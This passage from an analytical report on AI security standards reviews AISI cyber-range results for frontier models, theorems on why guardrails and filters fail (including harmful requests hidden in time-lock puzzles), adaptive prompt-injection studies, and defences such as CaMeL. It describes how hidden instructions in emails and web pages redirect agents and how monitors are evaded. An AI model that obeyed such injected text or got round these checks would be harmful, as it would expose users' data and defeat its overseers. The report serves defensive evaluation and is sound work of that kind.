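One of them, called The Last Ones, imitates a small and weakly defended company. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete them all, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system. A later version of Mythos finished it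 in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy. It has stronger security controls and, unlike the earlier range, no weak route planted for models to find. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 completed runs but needed 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

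These results do not mean that anyone can now use a chatbot to break into a real company's network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the reasons for caution: AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The comparison between models is more reliable than the absolute result, because GPT-5.6 Sol also ran without safeguards and made no progress.

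AISI also estimates how long a security task, measured by the time a human expert would need, a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability. In November 2025 it thought that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models have since beaten even that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A simple formula converts this into the growth during a drafting period:

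growth = 2^(months elapsed ÷ doubling time in months)

ISO/IEC 27090 took 18 months to get from enquiry draft to publication. If the length of tasks that models could handle doubled every 4.7 months, it would have grown about 14-fold in that period, or almost fivefold at the older estimate of eight months. Even in the ten months ETSI took, it would have grown more than fourfold at the faster rate. These figures are rough because they assume a steady trend, but the drafting periods look long at any plausible doubling time.

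Criminals may not have the most capable models, and companies put safeguards on the ones they sell. Open-weight models offer a way around those safeguards, because anyone can download and run them without the developer's supervision. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best models by six to ten months on cyber tasks. The gap has since narrowed, although AISI does not claim that open models will match the most recent jumps in capability. Even a ten-month lag is shorter than the 15 months ISO/IEC 27090 took after its enquiry closed.

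These results are limited evidence against AI security standards, because AISI measured how well AI attacks ordinary networks, not how well anyone attacks AI systems. The two overlap, since an AI system runs on ordinary servers and an intruder who controls them can steal the model or poison its data. But CEN-CENELEC's draft leaves those servers to conventional security standards, and the results provide little evidence about how fast prompt injection or evasion is improving.

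The results also complicate the critics' case because Zero Energy follows many of the best practices in cyber defence, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. If a network built on current advice can still be compromised, publishing that advice sooner would not have protected it. This is evidence for a capability gap, although a real company would add monitoring and staff who respond to alarms.

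Like the standards committees, AISI struggles to keep up, even though it does not need the approval of 34 countries. It spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and the models solved it the first time AISI tested them. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, had expected it to last much longer.

### One requirement, written two ways

Imagine a committee that wants to protect the network around an AI system from automated attackers. It could write a specific requirement:

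*The network shall withstand ten attacks by GPT-5.6 Sol.*

Or it could write a general one:

*The network shall withstand attacks by the most capable AI models available to attackers.*

The specific version is easy to check, because an auditor just runs the model ten times and counts the break-ins. Two auditors would usually reach the same verdict, and a hospital could compare two suppliers by their results. Going by AISI's tests, Zero Energy would pass. But a newer model could then take over the same network for a median cost of $168. The certificate would still be true, since the network does withstand GPT-5.6 Sol, but it would no longer be useful to the hospital. The committee could name a newer model instead, but after another three years of drafting, that model would be out of date too.

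The general version would not need rewriting when GPT-6.2 Astra came out, but it would leave the auditor to decide which models count as available to attackers, whether to test with safeguards off and how much money to spend. The budget can determine the result. In its April tests, AISI found that Mythos Preview kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes) and expected it to improve further beyond that. One auditor might make a single cheap attempt and pass a network that another auditor would fail after spending more, and both would be following the wording. A provider that assesses its own system has a reason to prefer the cheap attempt.

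A committee can ease this trade-off by keeping the general duty in the standard and moving the changeable details into a companion document. ETSI similarly has a separate document on how to evaluate systems against its baseline. Somebody still has to update the companion document, but they can do so without reopening the agreement on the duty.

Both European texts lean heavily towards general rules. ETSI writes broad principles, and CEN-CENELEC accepts alternative measures because techniques are still evolving. This is a sensible response to slow drafting, because a committee that expects to spend years on a text should not name a specific model in it. As a result, the published texts mostly contain loose rules that will stay current for years but are hard to enforce today. The flexibility gap is therefore often different from the one critics describe, in which rigid rules have gone out of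 date.

### Which requirements suffer from the delay

Some requirements hardly age, because they work whatever method the attacker uses. If an AI assistant has no access to a company's payment system, a malicious email can't make it transfer money, however the email is worded. The same is broadly true of rules on who is responsible for a system, where its training data came from and which events it logs. After the April tests, AISI recommended regular security updates, strong access controls, careful configuration and comprehensive logging, all of which a committee could have written into a standard in 2022. CMS similarly advised its clients to prepare for the AI Act by working now on durable measures such as data governance and risk management, so that any later change in the standards needs only small adjustments.

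Slow revision can even help with these. ISO27001security, though critical of ISO's pace, points out that good standards stabilise markets and improve from one edition to the next. A supplier can build a product around a stable rule on access, and an auditor can learn to check it properly.

Requirements that depend on what attackers can currently do go out of date much faster. These include lists of known attacks, fixed sets of test inputs, pass marks, the names of particular filters, and time limits. For example, a rule that staff must review security logs once a day seems reasonable if an intruder needs several days to take over a network. But GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so an attack like that could begin and end between two reviews.

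Decisions about scope can also become outdated. ISO/IEC 27090 does not cover attacks by one AI system on another. That exclusion may have seemed reasonable in 2022, but it is harder to defend in a standard published six months after Mythos Preview took over its first simulated company.

Late publication also causes problems when the content is still current, because nobody can audit against a standard that does not exist yet. For general security advice, the harm is modest. A company that wanted guidance in early 2025 could use the British code of practice, more than 20 months before ISO/IEC 27090 appeared. But a company that wants the legal benefit of a harmonised standard for AI security has no substitute, and has to wait for CEN-CENELEC to finish the text and for the Commission to cite it.

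## Whether a fixed set of safeguards can ever be complete

AISI's tests showed that two models could compromise one well-defended network. A mathematical proof could apply more widely, including to defences that nobody has built yet. In June 2026, NIST announced that Apostol Vassilev, one of its senior scientists, had proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, such as a jailbreak. The trade publication Help Net Security put this more bluntly in *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026).

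If that is right, a standard consisting of a list of safeguards can never be complete, however fast a committee updates it. But the theorem proves something narrower than the announcement suggests.

### How Vassilev's proof works

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, an article in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, Vassilev (2026) starts with an ideal chatbot that accepts prompts of any length. Its operator's policy forbids some prompts, such as requests for bomb-making instructions.

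The proof first shows that the set of forbidden prompts is infinite. If it were finite, one prompt would be the longest. But adding a harmless sentence to the front of that prompt would make a longer one that is still forbidden, which is a contradiction. So no finite list can contain every forbidden prompt. This alone doesn't rule out a perfect guardrail, because a short rule such as "block anything that contains the word *bomb*" can cover infinitely many prompts.

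Vassilev models a guardrail as a proof checker. The checker receives a statement T and a proposed proof p, and accepts only if p proves T. For example, T might be "the policy forbids prompt x".

The last step comes from mathematical logic. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that a machine can list and that can express basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. In 1974 Gregory Chaitin proved a version of this result based on the length of computer programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. A million repetitions of the letter "a" have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a million random letters have high complexity because the program more or less has to contain them. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026), a paper on the foundations of cryptography,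 notes that AI can find short descriptions of texts but can't always determine the shortest.

Vassilev applies Chaitin's argument to this statement about a forbidden prompt x:

K(x) > n

The statement means that every program that outputs x is longer than n bits. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement is true for infinitely many of them.

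Now suppose that the checker could confirm it for some forbidden prompt, however large n is. Someone could then write a program that goes through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, stops at the first proof the checker accepts, and outputs the prompt it is about. The program would have a fixed part of c bits, plus the number n itself:

program length ≈ c + log₂ n

If the fixed part of the program is 10,000 bits long and n is one million, the whole program is about 10,020 bits long, because writing down n takes 20 bits. But the program outputs a prompt that, according to the proof it found, no program of a million bits or fewer can output, which is a contradiction. So for large n, the checker can never confirm the statement for any forbidden prompt, even though the statement is true of infinitely many.

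### From the theorem to the claim about guardrails

Vassilev proves only that the checker can't confirm the complexity of some forbidden prompts, meaning the length of the shortest program that would print each one. This has little to do with security, because a chatbot's operator needs to know whether a prompt breaks the policy. For example, a filter can block a million random letters followed by a plain request for bomb-making instructions without knowing anything about the prompt's complexity. The proof therefore doesn't establish Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

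The proof also assumes that a program can tell which prompts are forbidden, since the program in the argument goes through every forbidden prompt up to a given length. This assumption is awkward because the operator could use the same program as a filter. On a more charitable reading, the program can list forbidden prompts one after another but can never confirm that a particular prompt will stay off the list. Chaitin's argument still works in that case, but a cautious operator's problem would then be clearing innocent prompts rather than catching forbidden ones.

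A filter that cannot prove a prompt is forbidden does not have to admit it. An operator could instead admit only prompts that the filter can prove harmless. In the extreme case, the filter would block every prompt, including every adversarial one. The chatbot would be useless, but it would still be a counterexample to the claim as NIST put it. An impossibility result about guardrails therefore needs a premise about usefulness, and Vassilev's theorem has none.

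Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal of Vassilev's argument, and the closest follow-up is sympathetic. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, credits Vassilev as an inspiration and looks at systems such as self-driving cars, where a verifier must certify that an action complies with a safety policy. The theorem is that, for large n, no verifier can prove the combined statement "x complies with the policy *and* K(x) > n", where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x. Hasan infers that no verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity.

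This has the same gap, because the second half of the combined statement may be the only part that is unprovable. If a policy bans a single word, a computer can certify any compliant text, however complex, by searching for that word. Hasan's own remedy is to attach a proof of compliance to each action, which would be impossible if the first half of the statement were unprovable.

### What changes when a filter has to be useful

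In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) consider a filter that reads a model's outputs. They call it exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They prove that if the model can produce any possible text, an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can take any text and determine in finite time whether the policy forbids it.

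A filter can exactly enforce a ban on a list of phrases, but not a ban on computer programs that would ever delete a hospital's records. Suppose someone adds an instruction to delete the records at the end of a program. If the original program never deletes them itself, the new program deletes them exactly when the original eventually stops. An exact filter could therefore determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this.

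If a policy is undecidable, every filter that blocks all forbidden outputs also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. Amer and colleagues add that blocking too much can also be unsafe, since a security tool might withhold information someone needs to recognise a weakness.

Infinitely many errors can still be rare in practice, because the theorem counts texts without considering how often anyone produces them. For any given pattern of use, some finite list of texts covers, say, 99.9999 per cent of what the model will output. A filter could pass the permitted texts on that list and block everything else. It would never let a forbidden output through, and it would wrongly block fewer than one output in a million. However, no general method can build such filters for an undecidable policy, so knowing that one exists is little help to an engineer.

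A low average error is also poor protection against someone who is trying to find the errors. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower bound for the damage:

expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

If α is the probability that a user is an attacker, σ is the probability that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter, and λ is the smallest loss this would cause, then the expected loss per use is at least ασλ. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, attackers succeed half the time, and each success causes at least £1 million of damage. The expected loss is then at least £50 per use, even if the filter hardly ever makes a mistake with ordinary users. This bound also holds for decidable policies, so it does not depend on Gödel's or Turing's results.

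*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a tool that rewrites prompts before the model reads them can't do three things at once: treat similar prompts similarly, keep the model useful by leaving safe prompts unchanged, and make every prompt safe. Suppose prompts lie along a scale of danger and count as safe below 0.5. The tool leaves prompts at 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. If it treats similar prompts similarly, with no sudden jumps, it must also leave unchanged a prompt at exactly 0.5, which isn't safe.

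A computer has checked this proof, but the proof alone shows only that a borderline prompt gets through. To show that clearly unsafe prompts do too, Bhatt and colleagues must also assume that danger rises more steeply near the boundary than the tool can correct for. They list defences that the theorem doesn't cover, including blocklists, output filters, changes to the model and tools that can refuse a prompt. The theorem rules out sudden jumps such as refusals, so most operators already have a way around it.

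### Finite prompts and the cost of checking them

Real chatbots can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as the context window, so the number of possible prompts is finite and the logical obstacle disappears. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact filter always exists if outputs have a maximum length, although no algorithm can construct it from the length limit alone when the policy is undecidable.

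Vassilev also gives a weaker version of the theorem for finite context windows. In one case of the proof, short programs can output every forbidden prompt, so the statement "K(x) > n" is false and the checker rightly rejects it. Vassilev counts this as satisfying the theorem, even though the theorem requires a *true* statement that the checker can't confirm. In the other case, the original argument applies, but it is still about the length of programs.

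Vassilev's discussion of resources is more convincing. No organisation could test every prompt that fits into a modern context window. Even with only lower-case letters and spaces, there are about 10^143 possible prompts of 100 characters, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But a filter doesn't need to go through them all, just as a computer can tell whether a number is even without a list of even numbers. For real systems, then, the question is whether a good enough filter can be built and run with the resources available.

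### Filters weaker than the model they guard

An operator usually wants a filter to use much less compute than the model behind it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models, no such filter can tell adversarial prompts from innocent ones.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a kind of puzzle from cryptography that is quick to set and slow to solve. In the version that Ball and colleagues use, the solution is

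r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two large secret primes, r is a random number, and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to square r, square the result, and so on, t times in a row. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. The person who set the puzzle knows the primes and can use them to take a shortcut.

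In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle and disguises it as an ordinary prompt. The model runs long enough to solve the puzzle and read the request, but the filter doesn't. Without the solution, the filter can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one, so it has to let both through or block both.

This is a stronger result than Vassilev's in several ways. It concerns harmful prompts themselves, it doesn't need prompts of unlimited length, and it includes a premise about usefulness, since the filter must let innocent prompts through with high probability. It also depends on some assumptions:

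- Time-lock puzzles exist. Cryptographers widely believe this, but nobody has proved it.
- The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
- Innocent prompts are varied enough to hide something in.
- The model is one that Ball and colleagues design for the purpose, which looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds in them.

The last assumption matters most. The theorem shows that such models can exist, but not that any company sells one. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may behave in a contrived way, but they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography often become real. In 2016, for example, thieves stole more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had seemed purely theoretical. This is a fair warning, but it isn't evidence about current chatbots.

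They also consider filters that read the model's outputs. For any model, they can construct a variant whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from ordinary ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. This result is further from practice because they have to invent the measure of harm as well as the model. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, prompt filters with more computing power than the model also fail.

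Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot achieve safety, but their proofs support only the weaker claim that no method of building filters that use little compute works for *every* model. A hospital that uses a well-understood model from a supplier it trusts may still get good protection from a filter. If the hospital downloads a model from an unknown source, however, someone could have trained a hidden behaviour into it, which is quite close to the situation the theorem describes. A filter couldn't make up for a suspect model, and the hospital would get more protection from following ETSI's requirement to assess the security risks of external components.

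### Guarantees about actions

An AI agent that handles payments can lose a company's money only by making a payment. If a separate program checks every payment, it may not matter whether anyone can reliably spot a malicious prompt. Amer and colleagues prove more generally that nobody can always tell from a program's text whether it will perform a harmful action, but that a monitor will make no mistakes if it sees each action before it happens, has a list of the harmful ones, and can stop them.

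Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system of this type in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*. Before the agent can act, it has to describe the action in a fixed format, which ordinary software translates into a logical formula. A program called a solver then checks whether the action would contradict a set of safety rules that people have written in advance. If it would, the system blocks it.

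One of their tests has a daily limit on transfers of 500. The rule is

total sent today ≤ 500

If the agent has already sent 300 and asks to send another 250, the solver refuses because the total of 550 would exceed the limit. The agent's justification for the payment makes no difference because the solver never reads it. A second rule stops the agent from changing the limit unless it has a high enough authority level.

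The security proof is short. The system starts in a state that obeys the rules. At each step it either blocks the action, which changes nothing, or allows it because the new state also obeys the rules. So every state the system can reach obeys the rules. This is nearly true by definition, but the assumptions are hard to meet. The formal description must match what the action really does, the agent must have no way to alter the rules, and every action must go through the check. The guarantee fails if, for example, the agent can also pay someone through a web form that the designers forgot to put behind the check.

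Wu and colleagues tested the transfer task with six language models, five of which produced usable results. Their system scored 100 per cent with all five and blocked no legitimate transfers. A second language model acting as a judge scored from 43.3 to 100 per cent, depending on the agent it was judging. In a separate test, one agent read confidential data inside a simulated company. The system then marked the session, and the rules barred marked sessions from the public internet, so the agent could not send the data out. Wu and colleagues present these tests as illustrations of how the system works. The tests are too few and too simple to show how it would perform in a real company with hundreds of tools.

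The system also can't prevent harm that nobody thought to write a rule against. If an agent sends 400 to a fraudster, for example, the solver approves the payment because it is within the daily limit. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the agent never breaks the written rules, not that it never does anything unsafe.

### Which requirements the results affect

The results matter most for a standard that treats filters as sufficient. If it required a chatbot never to give harmful advice, and defined "harmful" by the effect on the reader, a filter that inspects the chatbot's answers probably couldn't meet the requirement without also blocking good answers. Amer and colleagues recommend writing such a requirement as a tolerated error rate for a stated type of use and attacker, which an auditor could test. ETSI's requirement to withstand adversarial attacks specifies none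 of these, and if an auditor took it to mean all attacks, hardly any useful system would pass.

However, both European texts are more than lists of filters. CEN-CENELEC's draft explicitly disclaims any guarantee against all attacks, so a proof that no such guarantee is possible doesn't contradict it. The theorems also don't apply to requirements to keep logs, document training data or name the person responsible for a system.

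Vassilev's proof doesn't support choosing adaptive norms over standards. A set of guardrails is still finite after an update, so his conclusion, if correct, would apply to the updated set too. NIST uses the proof to support continuous monitoring and updating, but the case for that approach rests on making attacks more expensive, which is an economic argument that the theorem doesn't address.

Limits on access, which ETSI already requires, work best because they can hold against prompts that nobody has thought of yet. They help much less with a chatbot that can only answer questions, because the harm is in the text itself. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor faces the same problem as a filter in this case, since it has to judge the text before delivering it. A standard for such a chatbot has to allow for some rate of failure, and only experiments can show how high that rate is when attackers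 adapt to the defence.

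## Experiments on AI defences facing attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence by running a fixed list of known attacks against it and counting how many get through. This takes little effort, and two testers with the same list can compare their results. But the developer may have trained the defence on those attacks or very similar ones, in which case a good score shows only that the defence stops attacks people already know about.

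An adaptive attacker who wants a hospital's chatbot to reveal patient records tries one approach, sees how the chatbot responds, and changes the approach until it works. Critics who argue that complying with standards doesn't stop the attacks that matter need evidence from tests with this kind of attacker.

### Twelve defences, tested again

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr's team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, got through most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time.

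The defences were of four kinds: extra instructions in the prompt, training on examples of attacks, separate filters, and checks that rely on information meant to be hidden from the attacker. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work. Some attacks were programs that generated prompts, scored the results and kept refining the most promising prompts. The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 participants.

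Spotlighting, which marks the text the model should trust, let through as few as 1 per cent of the attacks on a fixed list but more than 95 per cent of the adaptive ones. For MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on attacks, the rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent. PIGuard, the filter that held up best, let through 71 per cent of the adaptive attacks. An auditor who relied on the original tests would have passed most of the twelve defences.

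These rates don't measure how likely an ordinary criminal is to succeed, because Nasr and colleagues gave themselves plenty of computing power. They wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, regardless of expense. They mostly tested each defence on its own, but they report that combining several filters did not stop the attacks either. They still recommend filters as one part of a wider defence, because filters are easy to add and block unsophisticated attacks.

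On a selection of the tasks, the human contestants together succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because it sets hundreds of people against one program, but an auditor who uses only an automated tool could still miss weaknesses that people would find.

### A contest with 1.8 million attempts

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a much larger contest, in which almost 2,000 people spent a month attacking agents built on 22 leading models. The security company Gray Swan AI hosted it in spring 2025, with AISI and several AI developers as sponsors. Each of the 44 scenarios gave an agent simulated tools and a policy to follow, such as not showing one patient's medical records to another. The organisers offered $171,800 in prizes for making the agents break their policies.

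The contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000, or about 3.4 per cent, succeeded. The organisers report an average of 12.7 per cent because they divide by user sessions instead of attempts. If a standard set a limit of 5 per cent without specifying the unit, these agents would meet it when measured by attempt but exceed it when measured by session.

Attacks hidden in outside material, such as web pages or emails, succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions, compared with 5.7 per cent for attacks typed directly into the chat. The rate for hidden attacks matters more for most companies, since an agent that can't read outside material is of limited use.

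Every model broke its policy in every scenario at least once. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack, and attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. A hospital that uses agents from two suppliers therefore can't assume that one will resist an attack that works on the other.

The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. A single attempt broke the policy in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the rate approached 100 per cent for most models. These figures are high partly because the organisers chose attacks that had already worked.

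### How a small risk grows with repeated attempts

Suppose a system passes a test in which 1 per cent of attacks succeed. If p is the success rate per attempt, n is the number of attempts, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance down to 1 per cent, the success rate per attempt would have to be about one in 10,000. A tester would need about 30,000 attempts without a single success to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is that low.

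Real attempts are not independent, and the formula tends to overestimate the risk. The table compares its estimates with measured rates for four models. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The others are from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the document in which Anthropic reports its tests of the model. Those tests used a newer set of attacks, so the Opus 4.5 figures are not directly comparable with the rest.

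| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |

The likely reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. If attacks always work in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99, the average success rate is 1 per cent, and making 100 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario gives the same 1 per cent chance of success as making one. An attacker who learns from each failure could succeed more often than the formula predicts, so the formula is a rough guide and not an upper limit.

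### Adaptive tests of the 2026 models

The rates in the table come from tests with fixed sets of attacks, which Anthropic warns can give a false sense of security. Anthropic also reports adaptive tests, in which an attack program developed by Gray Swan gets 200 attempts at each scenario. Across 40 coding scenarios, 7.03 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded, and the program succeeded at least once in 23 scenarios. Against Opus 5, 0.56 per cent of attempts succeeded, and the program succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios.

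This is a large improvement, but Anthropic tuned the attack program on earlier models before using it on Opus 5, so a program tuned on Opus 5 itself might do better. Anthropic was also still setting up the bug bounty in which outsiders would attack Opus 5 directly.

In another 14 scenarios, Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen. Attacks succeeded in 0.54 per cent of attempts, or about 15 out of 2,800. All of these successes came in a single scenario, where attacks worked about 7.5 per cent of the time. The overall average therefore understates the risk for a company whose agent does a similar task.

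Results also depend heavily on who designs the test. On the attacks in Anthropic's table, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than two other versions of the model, Terra and Luna. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 30.4 per cent of the time against Terra and 43.9 per cent against Luna. OpenAI's own August tests ranked the three in the opposite order. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time against Sol, 3.32 per cent against Terra and 2.94 per cent against Luna.

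In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. It also reported that the new model was more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

### What a pass mark would have to specify

A pass mark of "1 per cent" means very little by itself. A standard would at least have to specify the number of attempts and whether the tester counts successes per attempt, per session or per scenario.

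A standard would also have to specify what the attacker knows about the defence. MELON, one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, runs the model a second time with a different request and compares the actions it takes in the two runs. An automated attacker succeeded 76 per cent of the time with no knowledge of this check and 95 per cent of the time with full knowledge of how it worked. Assuming full knowledge seems better for a standard, because attackers can read published defences.

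The success of an attack also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the same model used a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the rate reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. Testing one model may also not cover everything a product does. When a safety classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's products can pass it to the older Opus 4.8, so a test of Fable 5.1 alone would not include Opus 4.8's answers.

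Finally, a result should be reported with its date, because it can become outdated within a year. By July 2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting results on the benchmark built from the 2025 contest because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Attacks that had beaten almost every model a year earlier were no longer useful for telling one Claude model from the next.

A requirement that covered all of this might read:

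*Testers who know every safeguard shall make 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, on the version customers use. Attacks shall succeed in no more than one scenario. The result is valid for six months.*

An auditor could apply this test, and a hospital could use it to compare two suppliers, but it would be demanding. In Anthropic's coding scenarios, Opus 5 failed in four of the 40 even with an extra safeguard, and none of the three other Claude models did better. A committee would have to decide whether to keep such agents off the market or raise the limit to four, and no experiment can settle that. CEN-CENELEC avoids this decision in its draft by leaving the provider to design the tests.

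### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

The twelve defences all try to detect malicious text or to stop a model from obeying it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues designed in 2025, assumes that some malicious text will get through and limits what it can do.

It splits the work between two models, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the address in a colleague's email. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program: find the email, extract the address, send the report. A quarantined model reads the email and returns the address, but cannot use tools. Ordinary software then runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before each action.

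If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's whole inbox, nothing happens, because the plan has no such step. If an attacker has changed the address, the software has a record that the address came from an untrusted email and can refuse to send the report there.

Researchers tested CaMeL on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 user tasks, 27 attacker goals and 70 simulated tools. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and completed about as many tasks as an undefended agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest.

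The security score is weak evidence by itself, because Spotlighting also did well against AgentDojo's fixed attacks before adaptive attackers defeated it. CaMeL's design is a better reason to trust it, since rewording an email can't add a step to a plan the agent has already made. An adaptive test by an independent team would still be useful. CaMeL was not among the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, and five members of that team had helped design CaMeL.

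Other defences can reduce usefulness far more. In AgentDojo tests reported in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), GPT-4o completed 61 per cent of its tasks while under attack with no defence. With a filter to detect injections, it completed only 32 per cent. With Spotlighting it completed 66 per cent, and repeating the user's request after the untrusted text raised this to 70 per cent. But both of these defences failed more than 95 per cent of the time against adaptive attackers. The usefulness scores are also somewhat unreliable. Some of AgentDojo's attacks overwrite information the agent needs, such as the details of a bill it has to pay, so an agent can resist the attack and still fail the task.

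Like other limits on access, CaMeL can't protect the content of an answer, so an instruction hidden in a CV might still get that CV a high score. The design suits tasks that an agent can plan in advance. A request to "deal with whatever these emails ask for" is much harder because the right plan depends on the untrusted text.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* applies the approach to groups of agents, where a malicious instruction in a database can reach one agent through another. According to the paper, the loss of usefulness should shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Other researchers have built related systems that track information flow or give agents only narrow permissions.

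Designs like these are easier to write into a standard than a pass mark is, because an auditor can check, without running thousands of attacks, whether the model that reads outside email has access to tools.

### Layers, monitoring and response

Some of the system cards also report tests of a model together with its safeguards. In browser tests of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. The success rate was 8.0 per cent against the model alone, 7.6 per cent with an older set of safeguards and 1.4 per cent with a newer one. A company could meet a requirement to "have safeguards" with either set, though the older one lowered the success rate by only 0.4 percentage points.

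By July 2026, Anthropic had a stronger combination of safeguards for browser agents, which checked both incoming material and outgoing actions. In 129 scenarios with ten attempts each, no attack on Opus 5 got past the safeguards, compared with 3.70 per cent that succeeded against the model alone. For the weaker Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 31.5 to 0.08 per cent, so it resisted attacks better with the safeguards than Opus 5 did without them. If the 1,290 attempts on the protected Opus 5 were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.2 per cent.

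These tests leave out the staff who watch for attacks and respond to them, which could make a big difference. Suppose again that each attempt succeeds 1 per cent of the time, but that a security team notices one failed attempt in 20 and shuts the attacker out. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is then

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17 per cent

however many attempts the attacker plans to make. Without the security team it was 63 per cent after 100 attempts, and still rising.

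Anthropic similarly notes that repeated attempts on a real system raise the risk of detection, but adds that a single malicious web page can attack every agent that reads it. An attacker could then make one attempt on each of 100 companies, and each security team would see only the attempt on its own company.

All these experiments test models, defences or products, and none follows an organisation that has adopted a security standard. They show that a company can install a recommended defence and still be vulnerable to a determined attacker, but not whether companies that follow ETSI's baseline suffer fewer breaches than those that don't.

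## What happens to organisations that follow security standards

ETSI's baseline is only a year old, so nobody can yet know whether the organisations that follow it suffer fewer breaches. Standards for ordinary cyber security have a longer record, and much of the best evidence concerns two schemes. That evidence is fairly favourable to Cyber Essentials, a British certificate for basic security, but not to the payment card industry's data security standard.

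### Five basic controls and 200 vulnerabilities

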